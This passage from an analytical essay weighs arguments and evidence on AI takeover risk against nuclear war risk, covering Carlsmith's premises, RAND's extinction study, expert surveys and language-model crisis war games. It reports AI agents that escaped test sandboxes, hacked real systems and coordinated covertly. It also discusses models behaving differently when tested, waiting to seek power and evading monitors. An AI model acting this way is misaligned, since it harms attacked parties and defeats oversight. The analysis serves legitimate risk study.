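Carlsmith called the final figure of about 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The individual estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but the premises are still a useful guide to where people disagree.

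Expected dates for very capable AI have moved closer since 2021. Carlsmith cited a median forecast of 2038 for the first AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus, while the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected it in 2032. A better objection now is that his definition of APS systems is too broad. Carlsmith acknowledged that it included some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. Someone who agrees that companies will soon build APS systems but doubts that the early ones will be strong enough to matter should give the later premises lower probabilities.

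In 2021 it was less clear that companies would want AI that plans. Translating text or classifying proteins does not seem to require planning, specialised systems are often more efficient, and companies might avoid AI that plans because of the risks. Carlsmith thought planning would be too useful to avoid, and that it might also emerge as a by-product of training sophisticated systems. The spread of coding agents supports the claim about usefulness. But a company can give an agent a task that ends within a day and limit its access. It is easier to show that companies want AI that plans than that they want AI with open-ended goals and control over important systems.

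Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that alignment would be much harder than building systems that merely look good enough to deploy. Some people argue that alignment is hard by comparing humanity with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI. Developers can also limit a system's abilities and the situations it encounters, so they may not need to get its goals exactly right. However, developers have trouble learning what those goals are. Rendall and colleagues noted that the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result.

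Carlsmith illustrated the premise about enormous damage with a threshold of $1 trillion. The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments caused far less damage than that. A failed attempt to seek power could lead people to shut an AI system down, so Carlsmith thought that a system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment while it waited for a better opportunity. This makes the premise hard to test, because a safe system and one that is waiting could both behave well.

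In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar compared similar claims with the available evidence. One of her preconditions was that some AI systems know they are AI and whether they are in training or deployment. Without that knowledge, a system could not choose to behave well only while its developers were watching. According to Rendall and colleagues, Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Rendall and colleagues also cited a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

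People could also correct the problem before AI disempowered everyone. Carlsmith expected that AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure and that humans might contain them each time. A serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. People have limited technologies before. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and scientists have avoided human cloning.

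The possibility that people will learn from early failures may be the best reason to doubt the takeover argument, because it does not require anyone to solve alignment in advance. But Carlsmith saw several ways this could go wrong. If AI automated its own development, it could improve too quickly for people to learn from its failures. Safe systems might cost more or perform worse, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. People might also miss some failures, or find that a system had made so many copies of itself that they could remove it only by shutting down the internet.

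Rendall and colleagues were particularly worried about competition, since the least cautious developer could determine the outcome for everyone. They cited a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, with several of the projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But a project that ignores safety endangers everyone only if it can keep up with the leaders.

Some people doubt that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, because they think any sufficiently intelligent system would recognise what is right. Carlsmith responded with the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would help it to lose, but it would not decide that winning was correct and start trying to win. He also thought that people might one day be right to share power with AI, provided they chose to do so and understood the choice.

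### How multiplying the estimates can mislead

Multiplying a long chain of estimates can make a risk look too small. Six premises that each seem 80% likely have a combined probability of only 26%. People may also underestimate the later premises because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. If misaligned systems had already done $1 trillion of damage, many people would judge the later premises more likely than they do today. Takeover might also happen in a way that does not fit the six premises.

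A chain can also make a risk look too large. Breaking a story into plausible steps may make the whole seem more plausible than it is, and the list may omit a necessary step. Someone who already believes the conclusion may assign overly high probabilities throughout.

Carlsmith acknowledged that arguments with many steps can be biased. As a check, he tried a shorter version with three premises, which also gave about 5%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he made both sets of estimates with the same view of AI. When he varied the estimates within limits he considered reasonable, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

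Lowering each of Carlsmith's first five estimates by ten percentage points gives a total of about 1.8%, and raising each by ten points gives about 12%. The superforecasters' median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4%, which falls between these totals, so two people who agree with nearly all of his reasoning could rank the dangers in opposite orders. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover different periods and kinds of harm.

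A single disagreement can matter as much. Suppose someone accepts every estimate but one, lowering the chance that power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity from 40% to 10% because people have contained other dangerous technologies. The overall estimate falls to about 1.3%. This person expects AI systems to become actors but still considers takeover unlikely.

### Neorealism and the pursuit of power

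Security analysts already have a theory of why actors with different goals might all seek power. According to neorealism, which is influential in international relations, states compete for power because no world government protects them. A democracy and a dictatorship may want different things, but both need to survive, and power helps them do so.

Rendall and colleagues pointed out that several arguments about advanced AI resemble this theory, including instrumental convergence and the argument that AI systems that do not prioritise gaining power may lose influence to those that do. AI may also serve states that want to expand their influence abroad, so even a system that obeys its makers could be dangerous.

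Rendall and colleagues also described a security dilemma between humans and AI, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe. Humans might fear that AI is about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might expect humans to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both prefer to cooperate. Fearon's commitment problem also seems to apply, since nobody could hold a powerful AI system to an earlier promise of restraint.

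However, neorealism assumes that states have no authority above them, while an AI system starts out on computers that a company owns, in a country with laws and a police force. Its developers shape its goals and can usually switch it off. Rendall and colleagues replied that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They quoted the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested that it might send its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. Rivalry between states could therefore help an AI system escape control.

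Neorealism is also only one theory, and even its supporters disagree about whether states seek as much power as possible or only enough to be safe. An AI system that needed only a little security might accept a compromise. Scholars who doubt that the theory explains states have no reason to find it more convincing when others apply it to AI, but those who accept it should find power-seeking AI less strange.

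### Fearon's objection to superintelligence

Fearon found it hard to reason about a system that could do almost anything. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he asked how anyone could usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of, and doubted the value of trying. He compared some of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

Fearon argued that if AI could hack the systems that control a country's nuclear weapons, the country could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI could then brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, he was not sure what anyone could do, but he suspected that nuclear weapons would no longer be among the country's five biggest problems. If planners assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere,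 by force if necessary.

Fearon thought it more useful to ask what superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a general's private coin toss, because it would lack the information. It could not reliably forecast a war years ahead, because too many small events affect the outcome. It might design a brilliant weapon, but people would still have to build factories, train soldiers and settle thousands of disagreements before they could use it.

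These limits make a takeover harder but not impossible. Carlsmith also expected laboratories, workers and physical experiments to slow AI down. But an AI system could pay people, lie to them or threaten them, as human criminals do, so it might not need mind control or perfect forecasts. Fearon put aside the case in which AI can influence the people in charge, but that case is close to what alignment researchers fear.

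Rendall and colleagues replied that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They also compared humans guessing how a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat gorillas.

Their reply shows that being unable to imagine a danger is weak evidence against it, but gives no evidence that the danger is real. It also overstates how dismissive Fearon was, since he was mainly explaining how to think about policy and took no position on AI as an independent actor.

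Carlsmith's definition avoids much of the problem because it does not depend on superintelligence. People can picture a system better than the best humans at hacking, persuasion and strategy, and test for some of those abilities. They can also ask Fearon's question about what such a system could not do.

### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries to work out what AI would need to do to kill everyone. The researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would prove them wrong.

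Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Vermeer considered pandemics and nuclear war more real threats than AI doom, but the team agreed to set its scepticism aside. It asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation would not count as extinction if some people survived.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. It considered nuclear wars in which governments give AI a part in launch decisions, AI deceives leaders into launching, or AI gains unauthorised control of weapons. The team thought some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because the explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the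 fallout would not cover all the world's farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill almost everyone, and AI might then hunt down the isolated communities that remained. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team did not rule this out but could not determine whether it was likely.

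The team considered heating the planet a true extinction threat. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave none. It was less clear why AI would be needed, since a person or government with enough factories might do the same thing.

To cause extinction, the team concluded, AI would need four things:

- the objective of killing everyone
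- control of the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed

Vermeer called extinction very hard to achieve but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". Someone might create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He still opposed shutting AI down, because people would give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain disaster. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety. Most of these measures would help whether the danger came from people or from AI.

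The study is more useful as a list of obstacles than as an estimate of how likely AI takeover is, because takeover does not require extinction. It also does not settle whether AI would want power, the main subject of Carlsmith's argument. Its finding about nuclear weapons offers little reassurance to people worried about war, since a nuclear exchange that leaves survivors could still kill billions.

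In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that the RAND team had the order of events wrong, because an AI system could take control before causing extinction. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone, only enough people to end resistance. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once in control, an AI system could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, or could cause it by neglect.

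The Rotterdam example shows that a small number of deaths can end resistance, but a German army was already in the country and the Dutch knew whom to surrender to. The Netherlands also regained its independence in 1945. To take over, AI would have to defeat every major power, some of which have nuclear weapons, and keep control permanently.

The reply also questioned why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. A commenter objected that even a hostile AI would have limited tools, and that critics who thought another method existed should describe it. The objection is fair for extinction but much weaker for takeover, which an AI might achieve through money, persuasion and control of computers.

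The two sides also disagree about whether AI would have to intend extinction. The RAND team thought nobody could cause it accidentally, partly because producing greenhouse gases on a large scale would require hiding it from human observers. After a takeover, though, nobody might have the power to object. Rendall and colleagues thought the main danger was AI that harmed people as a side effect, for example by using resources they need. They quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared this with flooding an anthill to build a hydroelectric project. On this view, the crucial step is the loss of control, and the RAND team did not try to estimate how likely that was.

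Specialists at RAND also disagree with one another. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* described a discussion among several of them. Welburn and Kalra did not think that AI currently posed an irreversible threat, and Kalra emphasised how resilient humans had been over millions of years. Boudreaux and Alstott thought that AI did threaten humanity's future, and noted that it could be catastrophic without causing extinction.

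### How AI experts divide

AI experts are also divided over whether AI is a tool or an actor. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

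Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field found that certain answers tended to go together and described two clusters of belief. Respondents in the "controllable tool" cluster thought future AI would have no goals of its own, people could simply switch it off, and others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

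The sample leaned slightly towards the actor view. About 37% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without their own goals, while 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge. About 35% thought people could always turn off AI systems that behaved badly. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some people who saw AI as a tool must have agreed with this too.

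Many respondents did not know the terms that alignment researchers use. Field counted people as unfamiliar with a concept if they had never heard of it or had only heard the name:

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI pursue the goals people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as power | 63% |
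| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

According to the paper's abstract, however, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. The two figures can't both be right, but either way, most respondents did not know the idea well.

The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these concepts. Field took this as a reason to explain the basic ideas better. But the survey does not show that learning the terms makes people more worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. Safety researchers, meanwhile, were somewhat less familiar than others with the practical side of machine learning.

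The averages for each profession suggest that much of the disagreement is about whether people could control AI, since the professions were fairly close on whether it would resist them. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 out of 5 on whether AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, compared with 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on whether people could always turn off AI that behaved badly, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry.

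This pattern rests on very few safety researchers, probably no more than ten. Field also did not survey security analysts as a group, so it is unclear which cluster they would join. The practitioners surveyed in 2026 don't fit easily into either cluster, because they took loss of control seriously but mostly thought extinction very unlikely. They may expect AI to behave like an actor but also expect people to stop it.

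## What each side accepts as evidence

Security analysts reason mostly from how states have behaved. They study wars, crises that almost became wars, military doctrine, intelligence reports and war games. Alignment researchers have no past takeover to study, so they use theoretical arguments, tests of AI models, incidents in which models misbehave, and trends in what AI can do. The historical record is also much shorter for wars that AI might cause than for war in general.

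### Past wars and base rates

States have fought often enough for scholars to compare how wars start and spread. The record supports the claims that leaders misjudge their rivals and that a rising power can alarm a declining one. There is less evidence about nuclear powers, which have fought each other only in limited clashes, such as the one between India and Pakistan in 1999. The record includes no clear case of a war that would not have happened without AI.

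Neither AI takeover nor a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity has ever happened, so both have a base rate of zero. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed about whether to use that figure for nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most common choice was to accept it, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to count as a catastrophe. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. Some left out the Second World War as too exceptional, which makes the count zero again. One team wrote that such choices changed estimates by a factor of ten or more.

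The tournament also asked about a smaller event, a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people at once by 2030. If Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as one event in 77 years, the historical rate gives a chance of about 10% over the eight or so years that remained. If they count as two, it gives about 19%. The superforecasters' median was 4%, and the median of the four nuclear experts who answered was 4.5%. Most of them apparently thought the 1945 bombings were a poor guide to the present risk.

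An event that has never happened can still be a risk. Some participants estimated an upper limit for such risks using the rule of three, under which the chance per trial is probably below 3/n after n trials without the event. For 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the limit is about 3.9% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely, so the rule excludes only very high risks.

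Laplace's rule of succession, another standard method, starts by treating every possible yearly risk as equally plausible and gives a 50% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. The tournament's median forecasts for the same date were 4% among superforecasters and 8% among nuclear experts. Those forecasts must therefore depend mostly on what forecasters believed about deterrence and how many people a nuclear war would kill.

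The same arithmetic is almost useless for takeover. If the relevant period began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four years without a takeover would rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%, and the most capable systems are only months old.

War has more of a historical record than AI takeover does. Leaders have had large nuclear arsenals for decades and have come through several severe crises without using them. This is evidence that deterrence works when leaders have time to think and their retaliatory forces are safe. But an AI-triggered war would happen because AI had changed one of those conditions, so this record is weaker evidence about the risk of such a war.

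### How a near miss becomes a probability

Many of the tournament's participants tried to get more out of the historical record by looking at near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the false warning of an American attack that Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed in 1983. An analyst can guess the chance that each episode would have ended in nuclear war, add the chances and divide by the number of years.

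Guesses about the risk of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis can differ enormously. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds that the Soviet Union would go all the way to war at between one in three and even. Someone who thinks both leaders were determined to avoid war might say 1%.

For 1983, the analyst has to imagine three further steps. Petrov would have had to report the attack as real, his superiors would have had to believe him without confirmation from radar, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch within minutes. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 20% for these steps give an overall chance of 5%, while 20%, 10% and 5% give 0.1%.

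The table shows what the two sets of guesses imply if near misses continue at the same rate.

| Analyst | Chance of war in 1962 | Chance of war in 1983 | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 33% | 5% | 0.5% | 32% |
| Reassured | 1% | 0.1% | 0.014% | 1.1% |

The results differ by a factor of about 30, although both analysts accept the same history. They would also have to decide which other incidents to count, and whether the resulting war would kill a tenth of humanity. The true risk could be higher because some near misses may still be secret, or lower because governments learn from them. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

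The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to Cold War near misses and to the failings of the leaders involved. One team called any adjustment for near misses "very subjective".

Survivorship bias is also a problem. As Payne points out in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use, so the reluctance to use nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks.

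Near misses are better evidence of how a war could start than of how likely one is. The 1983 alarm shows that a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, and that one officer's scepticism can matter. It is therefore reasonable to worry about officers who trust a machine too readily, even if nobody can say how often that would lead to a launch.

### Doctrine and intelligence

Military doctrine sets out how a state says it would use force. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Such statements are useful evidence of what governments want others to expect, and often of how their forces train.

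Declared nuclear policies are limited evidence of what frightened leaders would do. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war to deter a conventional attack, but its leaders may not know whether they would carry out the threat. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but its rivals cannot be sure it would keep the promise.

Intelligence can reveal what a government prefers to hide, such as a new missile or a secret order. But outsiders can rarely check it, so academics may have to trust officials who have seen it. AI could also make intelligence less reliable. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders in a crisis might face huge streams of AI-generated data, along with deception and propaganda, some of it from third parties who want a war.

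### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

War games let planners watch people make decisions in crises that have never happened. A game can reveal an option nobody had considered or a signal the other team misread. It cannot show how often real leaders would make the same choices, because the players know nobody will die and organisers can seldom repeat a game many times.

Language models can play the same game hundreds of times at little cost. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models each controlled eight imaginary countries in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably, in some cases to nuclear use. The model that escalated most was the only one its developers had not refined using people's ratings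 of its answers.

Elbaum and Panter, who work with the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, then repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut its average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling it to think about ways to calm the crisis before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature.

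The study did not measure whether the imaginary countries still achieved their aims, and a country that always gave way would have scored well. But it shows that a short instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour. The early results therefore provide little evidence about any fixed tendency to escalate, and a badly chosen instruction might make a model more aggressive.

Payne, at King's College London, designed a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the early Cold War. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

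Across 21 games and 329 turns, the results were alarming:

- At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.
- At least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack in 76%.
- No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.
- After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by making GPT-5.2's choices more extreme. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models, but in games with one, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne suggests that its training in restraint gave it a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome.

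The rules probably explain part of this. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. It also had no voters, allies or children of its own. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

Jensen and colleagues, from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used a simpler test and got calmer answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. For each scenario, eight models recommended what a state should do from a fixed list. The researchers varied the state and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

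In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were much more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the difference between its behaviour in Payne's deadline games and its answers here must come largely from the set-up. Having to win a contest over many turns puts different pressures on a model than answering a single question.

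The inconsistency of the answers may matter more than the averages. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since states have different doctrines.

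*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These studies matter for real command systems because officials may use language models to summarise intelligence or draft options, even if humans make the final decision. An officer who asks a model once might get a recommendation to make a nuclear threat, when asking again would have produced a conventional option. Armed forces could reduce this danger by repeating questions and testing each system with the instructions and documents it will use in practice.

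None of the studies shows how a president would respond to such advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts' answers to compare with the models'. Lamparth and colleagues had found in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but an experienced adviser might ignore a reckless suggestion. The games are also poor evidence that models desire power, since the models were playing roles given in their instructions.

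### Theoretical arguments for takeover

Takeover arguments draw mostly on theory, especially instrumental convergence. Theory can let researchers identify a danger before it happens, which is essential if the first successful takeover would be irreversible. Early nuclear strategists relied on deduction too, so security analysts can't reject the takeover argument just because it is theoretical.

A plausible theory may not provide much information about how likely an outcome is or what to do about it. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in vague terms. In their view, the usual arguments show that a disaster is conceivable but don't explain how a misaligned system would cause large-scale damage. Governments might therefore wait for clearer signs.

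Dubber and Lazar are just as critical of military AI ethicists, who they think have focused too narrowly on physical weapons. A drone that escapes control eventually needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, while a program can copy itself without any of these. They argue that states may build autonomous cyberweapons and lose control of them well before anyone builds a superintelligence. The two communities could investigate this specific risk together, although Dubber and Lazar wrote that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyberweapon.

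### AI models that entered real systems

Alignment researchers gained a new kind of evidence in 2026, when several organisations disclosed that AI agents had taken harmful actions against real systems or people during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

Anthropic described four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 spread harmful code to real systems and gained access to a company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

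Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also said it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

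The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, reports 19 instances in 122 attempts at two exercises. AISI knew of no resulting harm and was unsure how far the models recognised that they were dealing with real people. In October, AISI published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

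In a third case, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate the attack. METR is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They relied on the company for access, much as security scholars rely on governments for intelligence.

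These cases show that capable models can behave in seriously misaligned ways outside the laboratory. They also support part of the theory, since Mythos 5 looked for money and set up accounts to help it finish its exercise, a small example of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

These incidents do not show a drive to take power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination between agents. One of its models abandoned an attack after identifying its target as real, though it usually continued when researchers replayed the episode. The OpenAI case is more worrying because the agents worked together, but agents can cooperate on a task without seeking lasting control.

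The Anthropic and AISI tests were also unusual in giving models hacking tasks with some or all of their usual safeguards switched off. The choice of reference class matters as much here as it does for nuclear war. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as its four, which makes such conduct look extremely rare, while AISI's 19 instances in 122 attempts make it look common. Neither figure measures the risk from an agent that runs a company's software with ordinary safeguards.

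The incidents should change someone's mind less if that person would have expected them anyway. Suppose a sceptic gives the takeover argument a 10% chance of being right and thinks incidents like these were certain if it is. If the sceptic thinks they were 50% likely even if AI is only careless, the 10% should rise to about 18%. If the sceptic thinks they were 90% likely in that case, it should rise to only about 11%.

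Tests of models also have limits. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this serious. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the test could not show what they would do to a target they believed was real.

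One automatic monitor would also have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Tests can show that a model is willing to do something harmful, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it never would.

Observers disagreed about what the incidents meant. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI risk, described the OpenAI case as "exactly what has been predicted", to a degree its writer had not thought possible. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, saw it mainly as a failure of containment and argued that long-established cybersecurity practices still decide the outcome. Both could be right, since better containment would have prevented the damage without changing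 what the agents were willing to do.

Specialists in deterrence and nuclear policy do not seem to have said publicly whether the incidents changed their views. The closest response from a security think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, came before the summer. It noted that an earlier model's most worrying behaviour had emerged only after a 24-hour review, when staff were already using the model, and recommended releasing models in stages and monitoring them continuously. The paper treats loss of control as a practical security problem and takes no position on takeover.

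Politicians have begun to treat it the same way. In September 2026, a US Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by "rogue AI". METR's president told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually seen AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### How well forecasters have done

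Alignment researchers also extrapolate trends, such as scores on difficult tests or the length of tasks that AI can finish alone. These trends can stop, and although they can indicate when a dangerous ability might arrive, they don't indicate what a system would do with it.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and AI experts gave low probabilities to the progress that followed, and superforecasters did worse.

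Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on most of the other tests. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, the ability that made the 2026 incidents possible. They underestimated that result by 20 percentage points.

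Nuclear forecasts have had a much easier test than AI forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and general experts on existential risk gave 3.3%. It did not happen, but both groups had thought it very unlikely, so the result is little evidence about which forecast was better. The apparent reliability of nuclear forecasts is therefore no reason to trust them more than forecasts about AI.

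Forecasters' poor record on AI progress is a reason to doubt their low estimates of takeover, but only to the extent that those estimates depended on slow progress. One participant recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent advances in AI were hype. Anyone who gave takeover a low probability for that reason should now raise it, but test scores have not disproved the view that AGI will arrive soon and people will keep it under control.

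The tournament offers a rough measure of the difference. In the survey after it ended, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. Their median was more than four times higher, at 1%, if AGI arrived by 2070, but that is still a third of the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. The rest of the gap must come from other beliefs, such as how hard AI would be to control.

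Low estimates of AI-triggered war may need a similar correction. Analysts who expected AI to improve slowly may have assumed that states would have decades to protect their submarines and agree on rules for automated weapons.

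## How each profession frames a threat

Training teaches people which dangers to look for, and employers choose which ones to pay them to study. Security analysts and alignment researchers may therefore have different evidence to weigh, which might explain part of the gap between their rankings even if both groups reason well.

### Adversaries and planning cycles

Security analysts usually begin with a state that might want to harm another. They ask what its leaders want, what might change their minds and what its forces can do. Many analysts work for a government or hope to advise one, so they look for something a government can control, such as a weapon, a treaty or a budget.

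Nuclear material is unusually easy to control, as Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026. Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, so inspectors can account for a country's stock. The International Atomic Energy Agency has defined how much of each material is significant.

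Some people hope to control AI by tracking computing power, much as nuclear material is tracked. Panda thought the comparison had serious limits. The amount of computing power that makes a system dangerous is much harder to determine, and data, training methods and alignment matter too. Private companies also make and distribute most computing power, whereas states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes. An analyst who thinks takeover is possible may therefore have little to recommend to a government, and less reason to study it.

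Governments also plan weapons decades ahead. Pruet and colleagues observed that much of the debate over when far more capable AI will arrive had narrowed to whether it was two years away or ten. Both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change. Officials may still do nothing, because expensive preparations seem premature while experts disagree about what AI will do. Pruet and colleagues warned that this could create "a period of false stability".

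For their paper, they interviewed senior national security leaders and some economists. The 18 people they thanked included Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Many of the worries they reported were about the near future:

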